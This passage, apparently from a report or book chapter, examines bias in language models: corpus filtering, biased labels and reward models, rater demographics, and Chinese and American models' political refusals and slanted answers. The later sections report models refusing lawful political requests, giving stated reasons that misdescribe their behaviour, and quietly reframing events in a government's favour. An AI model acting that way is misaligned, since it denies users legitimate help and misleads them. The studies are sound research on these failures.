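The developers still found anti-Ukrainian propaganda in the remaining Russian text. They used a program to sort the Russian documents into 200 groups by the words they used, then deleted the groups whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects. This removed about 5 per cent of the Russian documents. Russian remained one of the larger languages in the corpus, with 77.5 billion tokens compared with 26.6 billion for Ukrainian.

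This could reasonably be called political censorship. A Latvian company decided which subjects a model may learn about from Russian speakers, and no law obliged it to delete the history. The topic filter discards an exile's report on the war along with a ministry's, and a post by a gay Russian along with an attack on gay people. Russian law already punishes people for publishing on these subjects, so the filter discards writing that some people took risks to publish.

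The developers answer that leaving the text in would also be a political choice. Publicly opposing the war can lead to up to 15 years in prison, and a model trained on what Russians still publish would pass the Kremlin's restrictions on to users in Riga or Tallinn. TildeOpen can still learn about the war from 33 other languages, and its developers say openly what they removed, which censors seldom do. They also admit that the filter may have deleted forums where Russians discuss their own society.

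This defence works better for the website filter than for the topic filter. The website filter removes text published by state outlets and keeps the exiles' writing, but the topic filter removes all text on the deleted subjects, including what the exiles wrote. A list of independent Russian-language publications to keep would have served the developers' purpose better, though it would have taken more work.

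Bergmanis and colleagues also treat Russian as a special case because, they say, people writing in the corpus's other languages can express a range of views on these subjects. Those languages include Serbian, Hungarian and Turkish. Li and colleagues class all the state media pages from Serbia and Hungary as controlled, along with at least 93.5 per cent of the non-English ones from Turkey. State media also make up a much larger share of Serbian text than of Russian. The different treatment may be justified, since a government can control its broadcasters without jailing its critics, but Bergmanis and colleagues assert this range of views without measuring it.

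They also did not test whether the filter worked. They ran no evaluation of political bias and warn that the model may still produce Russian propaganda. Results from other models suggest that a model's political bias is hard to guess without testing. In *Friend or Foe?*, Kamińska and Klynina (2026) questioned four open models that share a base model but had further training for different language communities. They asked about ten wartime narratives, including the claim that Russians and Ukrainians are one people and the denial of atrocities at Bucha. When the questions were in Russian, the model adapted for Russians rejected the Russian narratives most firmly, and the model adapted for Ukrainians rejected them least firmly.

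## Biased labels and preference ratings

Models learn from people's judgements as well as their writing. Label bias is a systematic gap between the recorded label and what it is meant to represent. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models*, a guide for hospital software, describes it as using "a biased proxy target variable in place of the ideal prediction target". A proxy is something easy to record, used in place of something harder to record.

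Suppose two groups each write 1,000 posts, and 100 of each group's posts are toxic. Raters flag all the toxic posts, but they also wrongly flag 5 per cent of the first group's 900 harmless posts (45 posts) and 15 per cent of the second group's (135 posts). A model that fits these labels perfectly flags 14.5 per cent of the first group's posts and 23.5 per cent of the second's, although 10 per cent of each group's posts are toxic.

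More posts from the second group wouldn't fix this error, as they would if the problem were missing data, because the same raters' labels would only reinforce the wrong rates. If those raters also labeled the test data, the model would get a perfect score and testing wouldn't reveal the error.

Having several people label each post reduces errors only if they make different mistakes. If each rater independently misjudges 15 per cent of harmless posts, a majority vote of three gets about 6 per cent of them wrong. If they all misunderstand the same expressions, the vote still gets about 15 per cent wrong.

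### Medical bills as a measure of illness

Labels can be biased even when no rater is involved. American hospitals and insurers use software to choose patients for extra care, such as help from a dedicated team of nurses. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined one widely used program at a large academic hospital, with records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. The program used insurance claims, but not race, to predict each patient's medical costs for the next year. The hospital automatically put forward patients with scores in the top 3 per cent.

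At that cut-off, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients had 3.8. Yet the program predicted costs about equally well for both groups. Among patients with the top 5 per cent of scores, care went on to cost $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. The error came from using cost as a measure of need. Care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues attribute this gap to barriers such as transport and jobs, and to mistrust and discrimination in medical care.

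The researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until Black and white patients at the cut-off were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the automatically selected group from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. The simulation used patients' actual health, which no one can know in advance, so it overstates what a better label could achieve.

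In a second, more realistic experiment, the researchers trained new models in the same way on different labels. The highest-risk group was 14.1 per cent Black when the label was cost, and 26.7 per cent Black when it was the number of chronic conditions that flared up. The model trained on chronic conditions was worse at finding expensive patients, but its highest-risk group still accounted for 12.1 per cent of all costs, compared with 16.5 per cent for the model trained on cost.

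Doctors could enrol patients with lower scores, but this did little to correct the bias. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black, compared with 18.3 per cent if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores. The study covers one program at one medical centre, as *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* notes, so other hospitals' figures may differ. But any program that predicts spending will underestimate the needs of people who get too little care.

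### Dialect in toxicity labels

Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, studied the toxicity labels that raters gave to two collections of tweets, of about 25,000 and 100,000, that researchers often used to train hate-speech detectors. The more a tweet's wording resembled African American Language, the more likely raters were to label it "offensive" in the first collection (a correlation of 0.42) or "abusive" in the second (0.35).

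Sap and colleagues then trained a classifier on each collection. The first classifier wrongly flagged 46.3 per cent of the inoffensive tweets in African American Language as offensive, compared with 9.0 per cent of those in white-aligned English. It also wrongly passed 7.9 per cent of the offensive or hateful tweets in white-aligned English as harmless, compared with 1.1 per cent of those in African American Language.

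These error rates are calculated on the assumption that the raters' labels are correct, so they show only that the classifier exaggerated a pattern in the labels. Neither they nor the correlation proves that the labels were wrong. The researchers who built the smaller collection found its tweets by searching for terms from a hate speech list, so the tweets aren't typical of either dialect.

Sap and colleagues got better evidence from a further experiment, in which they asked new raters about 1,351 of the tweets and varied what they told the raters. The table shows the percentage who answered "yes" for tweets in African American Language.

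| What the raters learned about the tweet | Offensive to you? | Could it offend anyone? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 26.9 | 42.5 |
| Its dialect | 23.2 | 33.1 |
| Its author's likely race | 18.0 | 30.1 |

The tweets were the same each time, so part of the original label reflected what raters didn't know about the writer. But some raters may only have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced, and three-quarters of all raters were white. A better check would have used dialect speakers' understanding of the tweets as the standard.

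Perspective, the toxicity classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit, also learned from raters' labels. It gave "I saw his ass yesterday" a toxicity score of 95 per cent and "I saw him yesterday" 6 per cent.

### How pooled ratings favour the majority

The labels that shape an assistant most directly are choices between two answers. A reward model scores each answer, and the Bradley–Terry model, the logistic formula introduced earlier, predicts the choice using only the difference between the two scores.

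The formula has no term for who the rater is, so two camps with opposite tastes can produce the same scores as one group that is unsure. Suppose 70 per cent of raters pick a blunt answer over a gentle one nine times out of ten, and the other 30 per cent pick the gentle answer just as often. The blunt answer wins 66 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1), and its score ends up 0.66 above the gentle one's. Separate reward models for the two camps would give gaps of 2.2 in opposite directions.

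The assistant then favours the blunt answer more strongly when the penalty for drifting from its starting model is smaller. With a penalty of weight β, the ideal result multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(*r*/β), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. If the two answers were equally likely at first, an assistant trained with β at 1 gives the blunt answer 66 per cent of the time, the same as the raters' split. Setting β to 0.1 raises this to 99.9 per cent, and a user from the smaller camp sees the gentle answer about once in 760 tries.

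Some routine data cleaning makes raters' preferences look stronger than they were. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), a survey of documents from five AI companies, reports that OpenAI dropped ties in its early work and that Anthropic dropped comparisons in which the rater's preference was weakest. Both practices discard evidence that two answers are about equally good.

A reward model can score responses differently for the two camps if something in the conversation, such as the user's dialect, suggests which camp the user belongs to.

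### Reward models and African American Language

*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 open reward models on 1,843 prompts from RewardBench, a standard test. Each prompt has a better and a worse answer, and a model is right if it scores the better one higher. A program rewrote the prompts and answers in African American Language, using grammar and pronunciation rules that speakers had checked.

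All 17 models were less accurate on the rewritten text. The average drop was 4 percentage points, the largest was 7, and the difference was statistically significant for 12 models. One model correctly preferred a refusal when the prompt was "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" but preferred the answer "1234" when the prompt was "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

Mire and colleagues also compared the scores that each model gave the same answer in the two dialects. Every model scored the mainstream version higher, by 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations. Every model also gave higher scores to answers in mainstream English even when the prompt was in African American Language. An assistant trained with these scores would learn to reply in mainstream English whichever dialect the user wrote in.

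Results were mixed for text written by people. Mire and colleagues scored 2,365 pairs, mostly tweets with human translations. Six models significantly preferred mainstream English, nine preferred African American Language and two showed no clear preference. These texts had no prompts and didn't resemble an assistant's answers, so they aren't a fair test of reward models. But the rewritten answers are flawed too. One contains "deh owner of deh device" and "It important to respect your partner privacy", and when people checked the pronunciation rules on social media posts, they rated the results only about 3 out of 5 for naturalness. A reward model that marks down odd spelling would give the rewritten answers much the same scores.

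It is also unclear whether biased labels caused the drop in accuracy. The ratings used to train these models contain very little African American Language, so the models may have had too few examples to learn from. In that case, more ratings of text in the dialect could fix the problem, but if the raters disliked the dialect, more ratings from the same people would not help.

Yang found a less consistent pattern in ten reward models, most of them newer. Yang kept the answer fixed and changed only the dialect of the question. Eight models gave significantly different scores, but the differences were small and their direction depended on the task. On average, the models favoured standard English for programming problems and African American Language for planning and logic. When Yang tested words one at a time, those found only in dialect texts scored higher than those found only in standard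 English. Together, the two studies suggest that reward models handle the dialect unreliably, but they don't suggest that the models penalise it everywhere.

Some users may want an assistant to favor mainstream English. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American Language found a chatbot that used the dialect less trustworthy and less suited to its role than one that used standard English. They also warn that racial bias from pretraining can persist covertly after training on preference ratings.

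Ratings can favour some groups of people even when raters are judging something else. In *From Preferences to Prejudice*, Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025) studied two large sets of human choices between AI-generated images. Both sets favoured images of white people, and reward models trained on them favoured such images more strongly. When the researchers used image reward models to train a video generator, its portrayals shifted towards whichever gender the reward model preferred. Three AI models judged the gender and ethnicity of the people in the videos, so these measurements may also be biased.

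### Who rates the answers

Developers have published little about their raters, and most of what they have published concerns two projects from 2022. OpenAI described the people who rated answers for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, and Anthropic described the raters for a forerunner of Claude. The table is based on Chalkidis's summary.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Recruited through | Upwork and Scale AI | Mechanical Turk and Upwork |
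| Background | 53% Southeast Asian, 17% American | All based in the US, 68% white |
| Age | 75% under 35 | About 80% aged 45 or under |
| University degree | 90% | Over 70% |

OpenAI selected its about 40 raters partly for agreeing with its researchers, and acknowledged in its paper that it was "aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". Anthropic didn't select raters for agreement and mostly let them decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant.

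Contract workers have little power. When a company chooses raters who agree with it and writes their instructions, their labels mainly reflect the company's judgement. The raters' own backgrounds matter more when the instructions are loose. Both groups of raters were young and highly educated. This fits the finding that early models poorly matched the opinions of Americans over 65, but it doesn't prove that the raters caused the mismatch.

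Companies also train models on ratings they didn't collect themselves. Anthropic first trained its reward models on votes from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia. Meta used Anthropic's published ratings, among others, while it was collecting its own for Llama 2. So a model can be influenced by another company's raters, and by website users who were voting for their own reasons.

Chalkidis found no demographic details about the raters for later GPT and Claude models, nor for any version of Gemini, Llama, Gemma or Qwen. Journalists have reported that companies send much of this work to poorer countries. Companies have also become more secretive about data in general. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) found that AI companies' average transparency score had fallen from 58 out of 100 to 40 in a year, and that training data was among the subjects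 they disclosed least about. Some of the fall came from changes to the index's criteria and the addition of new companies, but most companies scored in both years did worse.

### Ratings written by AI

Human raters also do less of the work than they used to. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a language model compares the answers instead. Anthropic's version, Constitutional AI, gives that model a written list of principles to apply. According to Chalkidis, Claude's early constitution drew on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and encouraged the model to consider non-Western perspectives. Meta has acknowledged that models generated most of the training data at this stage for Llama 3.

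This moves the main decisions from the raters to whoever writes the principles. Outsiders can read and dispute a published principle, whereas nobody can inspect the reasons behind 100,000 ratings. But a few employees may now decide what a larger and more varied group of raters used to decide.

The principles don't fully determine the AI judge's verdicts, however. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, a philosophical study of what raters are for, Coyne (2026) points out that a model applying a word such as "harmful" relies on the meaning it learned from its pretraining text. If most of that text treats a dialect as rude, the judge may do so too, even under a principle that forbids discrimination. The judge has usually been post-trained as well, so its verdicts can also reflect the habits of earlier raters.

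### Wider pools of raters

The obvious response to unrepresentative raters is to recruit different ones. PRISM, a 2024 dataset from Kirk and colleagues, contains ratings of 21 models' answers by about 1,500 people from 75 countries. Mire and colleagues single it out for documenting who its raters are. That documentation allows researchers to compare groups or train a reward model on one group's choices alone.

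A wider pool of raters may change the finished model less than its makers hope. In the example of the blunt and gentle answers, suppose the developer raises the smaller camp's share of raters from 30 to 45 per cent. The blunt answer then wins 54 per cent of comparisons, down from 66, but with β at 0.1 the assistant still gives it 83 per cent of the time. If the smaller camp makes up only 10 per cent of the public, a representative pool would reduce its influence.

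To protect a small group, a developer has to change how it combines the ratings. Coyne describes two ways to do this. "Jury learning", from Gordon and colleagues (2022), predicts how each rater would label an example and lets the developer choose which kinds of people are on the jury. A method by Ramesh and colleagues (2024) gives priority in training to the groups whose preferences the model fits worst. With either method, someone has to decide which groups to consider.

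There is little direct evidence of how a diverse pool of raters affects a large assistant. Chalkidis (2025) found that no developer in the survey had adopted such ideas. The closest test, by Huang and colleagues (2024), changed the model's rules instead of its raters. They trained one model on a constitution that about 1,000 American adults had helped to write and another on Anthropic's own. Chalkidis reports that the model with the public's constitution showed less social bias on many measures and was more willing to engage with contentious topics.

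Cai and colleagues provide evidence that different preferences can change a model substantially. When they altered the mix of people in the image ratings, the video generator's portrayals shifted accordingly. But they designed those preferences to produce an effect, and real groups of raters probably disagree much less. Durmus and colleagues' 2023 survey results are another reason for caution, since the amount of training on ratings barely affected whose opinions their model matched.

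### When raters disagree about values

Label bias is a gap between a label and what it stands for, so it is hard to define when people disagree about the right label. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates label noise, where raters make mistakes, from preference ambiguity, where there may be no single correct preference.

Suppose an assistant tells a joke about a religion, and 30 out of 100 raters, nearly all of them believers, find it offensive. The majority label is "not offensive", and whether that label is biased depends on what the developer wants to know. If the developer wants to know whether the joke breaks company policy, the company's view is the correct answer and the believers may be mistaken. If it wants to know how many people the joke offends, the correct answer is a percentage, which a majority label doesn't record. If it wants to know whether the joke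 offends believers, the majority label is wrong. The choice of question made a large difference in the table of tweets above, where raters were far more likely to think a tweet could offend someone than to be offended themselves.

The developer might instead ask raters whether an assistant *should* tell such jokes. Two raters can agree on every fact about who would be hurt and still answer differently, so using more expert or more careful raters wouldn't settle the question.

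Coyne distinguishes three roles for raters. They can extend the designers' judgement, supply evidence about facts or public opinion, or exercise authority as a sample of the public. If raters only extend the designers' judgement, resembling the designers isn't a flaw. By that standard, OpenAI's 40 raters weren't biased, and critics are objecting to OpenAI's choice of standard.

If raters have authority, they act as a small legislature, and the developer must choose them fairly and accept their decisions. A skewed pool can then be criticized as unfair even if its labels are accurate. Coyne notes that majority rule is easier to accept when people who lose one vote can win others. A small religious community might lose every vote on jokes about its faith, so majority rule is hardest to defend on the questions such a community cares about most.

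Coyne warns that a developer could choose raters who agree with it but present its model's behaviour as the public's decision, which would make the developer appear less responsible for the results.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that people often answer without having a settled opinion, so some disagreement between raters doesn't reflect a difference in values. In two sets of ratings, removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's judgement about harm for 18.6 per cent of prompts. It would be sensible to check whether raters give the same answer twice before treating their disagreement as a clash of values. But removing inconsistent raters is also a choice about whose answers count, because it excludes members of the public who are unsure.

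On some contested questions, a developer can avoid taking a side by training the assistant to explain who disagrees and why. This works when a user asks whether a joke is offensive, but if the user asks for the joke itself, the assistant has to either tell it or refuse.

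## Whether the data or the developer is responsible

An assistant that slants its answer to a political question, or refuses to answer, may have learned this from its training data, in line with the argument's second premise. But its developer may also have added the behaviour afterwards, through example answers, preference ratings or rules about what to refuse.

The two explanations predict different results.

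| Comparison | If the corpus is the cause | If later rules or ratings are the cause |
|---|---|---|
| A base model and its finished assistant | Both show the slant | Only the assistant shows it |
| One model in two languages | Answers differ, because the text in each language differs | Answers are similar, unless the rules cover only one language |
| Two companies' models in one language | Answers are similar, because the corpora overlap | Answers differ with each company's laws and policies |
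| Usual symptom | Errors, gaps and borrowed phrases | Stock refusals |

These predictions are rough. Raters who read only Chinese could cause a gap between languages even if the corpus did not, and two companies' models can differ because they were trained on different corpora.

Training data and post-training can also combine to slant a model, when the data contains slanted text and post-training makes it the usual answer. Suppose half of what a base model learned about China is in the voice of state newspapers, which side with Beijing 90 per cent of the time, and half is in a foreign voice that does so 10 per cent of the time. On a question that suits both voices equally, the model sides with Beijing half the time and looks neutral. If post-training then makes the model use the newspaper voice for nine answers in ten, it sides with Beijing 82 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1).

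Finding that a model's slant comes from its training data doesn't excuse the developer, who chose the data. The studies below examine what causes the slant, not who is to blame for it.

### What Chinese law requires

In China the state regulates both the text AI models are trained on and the answers they give. The political scientists Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu describe the rules in *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China*. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 4 requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibits content "inciting subversion of national sovereignty or the overturn of the socialist system". Companies must ensure that their training data are lawful. They must also prevent illegal content by screening and retraining their models. Under Article 17,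 a service with "the capacity for social mobilization" has to pass a security assessment and file its algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China before it opens to the public.

Developers must also keep a list of at least 10,000 keywords, according to *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*, published by the Central European Institute of Asian Studies (CEIAS). The lists are secret, but CEIAS expects them to include the names of top leaders, Tiananmen, Xinjiang, Tibet and Taiwan. A company could use its list to delete documents from training data, block users' questions, or both. By November 2025, 611 services and 306 apps had completed the registration.

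Enforcement also covers both training data and output. Pan and Xu quote the regulator's report on a 2025 campaign, during which the developer Baichuan stopped using "questionable data sources" and tightened its rules for crawling the web, which affects what a model learns. Other companies, including 360, improved the software that blocks politically sensitive content, which affects what users see. So when a Chinese assistant gives no information about a dissident, the cause could be the training data or the blocking software, and the law could have influenced both.

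### Refusals by Chinese models

Pan and Xu asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics. They took the subjects from Human Rights Watch reports, Wikipedia pages that China had blocked individually, and events that censors had removed from social media. They put each question to nearly every model in 100 separate conversations, and counted short answers containing phrases such as "sorry" or "I cannot" as refusals.

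In Chinese, Baichuan's model refused 60 per cent of the time, DeepSeek's about 36 per cent, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 per cent and ChatGLM 10 per cent. The American models refused between 0 and 2.8 per cent of the time. All the models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but that difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and American models. Pan and Xu conclude that the training text can't account for the whole gap, because switching to English should then have removed most of it.

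That inference isn't conclusive, because what a model learns in one language can affect its answers in another. When Waight and colleagues trained Llama on scripted Chinese news, its answers changed in other languages too. Text that a Chinese model learned in Chinese could therefore affect its English answers, in which case comparing its answers in the two languages would understate that text's influence.

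Pan and Xu's other main test has a similar weakness. The Chinese and American models behaved much more alike on 30 less sensitive questions, which is evidence against the idea that Chinese models are simply less capable or more cautious. It isn't evidence against censored training data as the explanation, because censors also leave text on less sensitive subjects alone.

The wording of the refusals is better evidence that the developer is responsible. ChatGLM would apologise and say that "as an AI assistant" it could only provide objective information. People seldom write like that on the web, so a model is unlikely to have learned this wording from ordinary text, censored or not. Gaps in the training data should instead make a model's answers vague or wrong, and Pan and Xu found some answers like that too. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize,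 as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate about 22 per cent of the time, compared with 6 to 10 per cent for American models.

The release dates also fit the legal explanation, but only loosely. ChatGLM, which refused least of the four, was the only Chinese model released before the Measures took effect. But it came from a university, which might explain its behaviour equally well. Pan and Xu say their study doesn't show that regulation caused the refusals.

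Comparisons between countries also depend on which models researchers pick. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares refusals of harmful political requests with refusals of equally harmful non-political ones, such as help with ordinary crime. The gap between Chinese and American models was 18.4 percentage points wider for the political requests. But 17 of the 70 ways of dividing the eight models into two groups of four produce a difference at least as large, and the difference disappeared when the researchers left out GPT-4o and Gemini.

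Liu and colleagues' main experiment avoids the problem by comparing each model with itself. They wrote 72 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, each in three versions that differed only in whether the cities and government named were Chinese, foreign or invented. The four Chinese models (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6) refused 86.1 per cent of the requests set in China, 24.0 per cent of those set abroad and 28.5 per cent of those set in invented places. Kimi, for example, gave a practical plan for organising a petition in a Canadian city, but for Chinese cities it withheld the plan and pointed the user to official channels.

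If a model can plan a Canadian petition but refuses to plan a Chinese one, missing knowledge of how petitions work doesn't explain the refusal, so the model must have learned to treat China differently.

Liu and colleagues also varied whether requests only expressed an opinion or involved organising people, and whether they supported or criticised the government. The table shows the percentage of requests that the Chinese models refused, averaged over the three settings.

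| | Supports the government | Criticises the government |
|---|---|---|
| Expresses an opinion | 23.6 | 41.7 |
| Organises people | 53.7 | 65.7 |

Organising raised refusals by 27.1 points on average, and criticism raised them by 15.0. The models were more likely to refuse to help with a rally for the government than with a written complaint against it. For comparable activities with no political content, organising raised refusals by only 8 points.

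This resembles the way Chinese censors treat social media. Earlier research by Gary King, Pan and Margaret Roberts found that censors leave a good deal of harsh criticism online but delete posts that could bring people together. But the resemblance doesn't show whether the models got the distinction from their developers or their training data. A company that reads "capacity for social mobilization" in the Measures might write rules against helping people organise. A corpus from which censors have deleted calls to gather could also teach a model that such calls are unusual or forbidden. Liu and colleagues say their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

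Two further results suggest that the developer is more responsible than the data. The Chinese models refused 42 per cent of the requests that criticised a government without organising anyone, which is stricter than the censors' own practice. Liu and colleagues then asked the models to classify the requests instead of carrying them out. The three models that fully complied correctly classified this kind of criticism as non-mobilising 95 per cent of the time. These models could therefore distinguish criticism from mobilisation, but their refusals only partly reflected that distinction. One would expect such excess caution from a company that risks punishment for a forbidden answer and loses little from an unnecessary refusal.

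The other result comes from repeating the experiment in Chinese. The effect of organising hardly changed, at 29.2 points, but the gap between requests set in China and those set abroad shrank from 62 points to about 20. If the models had learned their caution from Chinese-language text, the gap should have grown. Part of the drop came from the models dodging more requests without openly refusing them, which they did in 23 per cent of their political answers in Chinese and 2 per cent in English. Counting those answers as refusals widened the gap in Chinese, but it was still smaller than in English.

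### Refusals by American models

No Chinese regulator approves Claude or GPT, yet the American models in the same experiment showed the same pattern, but more weakly. They refused 22.9 per cent of requests set in China, 0.3 per cent of those set in invented places and none of those set in foreign democracies.

A larger test by the Oversight Board found that this caution extends to other governments. The Board is a body of outside experts that rules on Meta's content decisions, and a trust that Meta set up pays for it. Its *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) tested ten models in March 2026 by asking for a protest flyer or a satirical limerick about the leaders and institutions of ten places. Five were countries that punish criticism of the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey), and five were places that don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United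 States). On average, the models refused 34 per cent of the requests about the restrictive countries and 14 per cent of the others.

The averages conceal large differences between models. The table gives the refusal rates for eight of the ten.

| Model | Permissive places | Restrictive countries |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
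| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

Google made both Gemini models and presumably trained them on similar text. One refused nearly a third of the requests about restrictive countries and the other refused none, so that text alone can't explain the refusals. Post-training more likely explains the difference, but Google hasn't disclosed enough about either model for anyone to be sure.

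The refusals don't follow foreign laws against insulting leaders very closely. Gemini 3 Pro did mention such laws when it declined to criticise the King of Thailand. But Turkey prosecutes people who insult the president, and Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick still produced all five flyers requested against Recep Tayyip Erdogan. Taiwan has no such law in force, yet it had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten places. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused four of the five requests for a flyer against Taiwan's president, Lai Ching-te, and none of those against Donald Trump or King Charles.

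These results look like the effect of a general instruction to be careful with sensitive subjects, applied by a model that has learned from its training data which places count as sensitive. If so, the caution comes from the developer and the choice of countries comes from the data. A rule to follow local law would not produce these results. The Board thinks that weak associations in the training data might explain some of the differences and that post-training probably explains the more consistent ones.

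The models' own explanations don't help determine whether the data or the developer is responsible. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to make a flyer against Erdogan, it wrote that it couldn't do so for "any political figure, regardless of country", but it did make flyers against Trump. As the Board points out, a model's stated reason is also generated text and may not describe what happened inside the model.

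Concern for the user's safety is another possible motive. The flyer request mentioned a protest in the country concerned, and someone who hands out flyers against Xi Jinping in Beijing may go to prison. The Board sent its requests from Australia, but their wording didn't indicate this. The Board warns in its report that a protester in Brisbane might get no help with a flyer about China. That worry is reasonable, but the Board didn't test a request for a flyer to be used outside the country concerned.

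The opinions that models gave fit the safety explanation. The Board also asked models whether there were good reasons to join a protest, and counted 232 answers that advised against protesting in a restrictive country. The accompanying reasoning mentioned "risk" in 57 per cent of them, compared with 12 per cent of similar answers about permissive places. Llama 4 Maverick often advised against protesting, but it said no whenever it answered whether to support one of these governments, so a model can evidently refuse to help a government's critics without expressing support for the government.

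Liu and colleagues' figures also support this. In the American models, organising raised refusals by about 7 points when the activity supported the government and by about 22 when it opposed it. In the Chinese models, the increases were about 30 and 24 points. The increase in the American models was larger where the user would be in more danger, whereas in the Chinese models it was large for both kinds of organising. The refusals probably have different causes, even though they look alike to a user.

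### Slanted answers without a refusal

A count of refusals misses answers that are fluent, on topic and slanted. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for such answers from models that describe pictures in *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*. They showed 200 images on politically sensitive themes, such as the man who stood in front of the tanks in 1989, to seven Chinese models and two from elsewhere, and asked neutral questions in Chinese and English. In a separate test, they gave the models only the name of a person or event. Two AI judges read all 21,708 answers and marked those that advanced the Chinese government's account, for instance by calling a detention camp in Xinjiang a vocational training centre. On a sample, the judges agreed with the majority of three human experts 89 per cent of the time.

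Both the language of the question and the model's developer made a difference. Asking in Chinese roughly tripled the odds of an answer that favoured the official account, and it did so in every model, including the two that weren't Chinese. Chinese models gave such answers more often than the others, by a factor of between 1.6 and 3.2 depending on the judge. The two effects seem to be independent, so their effects on the odds multiply. Suppose a non-Chinese model favours the official account 5 per cent of the time in English, which is odds of 1 to 19. Asking in Chinese raises the odds to 3 to 19, or 14 per cent. If having a Chinese developer doubles the odds, a Chinese model asked in Chinese has odds of 6 to 19, or 24 per cent.

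The increase in the foreign models is hard to attribute to Chinese regulation, but it fits the evidence that Chinese text itself contains official wording. Ko's *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* found something similar in text-only models. Of 17 models, 15 took measurably different positions on Taiwan's sovereignty in Chinese and in English, and the models from Chinese companies again had particularly severe problems.

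Yang and colleagues also compared four generations of Alibaba's Qwen models. Explicit refusals fell with each generation, while answers that favoured the official account became more common. They describe this as a shift from visible to invisible censorship. Users who get a confident description of the wrong event don't know to look elsewhere, as they would after a refusal.

The trend may have causes other than a change of policy at Alibaba. The models gave the official account mainly when they recognised the subject, even from a silhouette if the image was famous enough. Newer models probably recognise more images, so they would give that account more often. The four Qwen models also differ in size, and the latest has a different design. All nine models in the study have only 7 to 12 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for the large models that most people use.

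### Before and after post-training

The most direct way to separate the two explanations is to test the same model before and after post-training. *It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) did this with seven pairs of open models, each a base model and the chat model its developer made from it. Three pairs came from Western companies (Mistral, Meta and Google) and four from Chinese ones.

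They wrote 79 short stories about a dispute between two countries and filled in the names from a list of eight. In one, a military aircraft from country A enters country B's airspace and B shoots it down, killing the crew. The model then had to say which country had acted more justifiably, A or B. Bladon and Bent didn't wait for a written answer. They read off the probability that the model gave each letter and calculated the log-odds,

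log *P*(China) − log *P*(other country),

after averaging over both orders of the names. Zero means no preference. A score of +1 means that the model favours China by about 2.7 to 1, and +3 means about 20 to 1.

They also asked which country had acted *less* justifiably. A model that really prefers China should reverse its answer, whereas one that is only reacting to the wording might not. The main results use the 31 stories in which the answers usually reversed. The table shows the scores of the four Chinese pairs in English.

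| Model | Base | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (Alibaba) | −0.15 | +2.91 |
| Baichuan 2 | −0.25 | +0.17 |
| GLM 4 (Zhipu) | −1.47 | −0.10 |
| Yi 1.5 (01.AI) | −0.47 | −0.72 |

Post-training moved Qwen from slightly worse than even odds for China to about 18 to 1 in China's favour. Its base model had read a lot of Chinese text but showed no significant preference, which is strong evidence against the idea that such text automatically produces a pro-Chinese model. Post-training moved the three Western models in the opposite direction, by 0.72 to 2.04.

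Qwen is the only one of the seven that ended up clearly favouring China. Baichuan's chat model can't be distinguished from a neutral one, and Yi shifted against China. Six of the seven pairs shifted in the direction expected from the developer's country, but seven coin tosses would split at least that unevenly one time in eight. A test that accounts for the size of the shifts gives stronger support, since an average shift that large would occur by chance about 3 per cent of the time.

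Several exclusions limit the result. Bladon and Bent dropped an early DeepSeek model because it gave similar answers to the two opposite questions, very small models because they always chose the same letter, and InternLM because its code wouldn't run with their software. They treated GLM's base model separately because it behaved so unlike the others that it may already have been trained on some instruction data. Mistral's base model hardly ever answered with a letter, so its score is unreliable.

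They also left out Taiwan, Tiananmen, Xinjiang and Hong Kong, because the stories needed two countries in matching positions. They expect Chinese companies' preferences to be strongest on these subjects, which are also the ones Chinese censors care about most. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the topics covered in most other studies of Chinese models.

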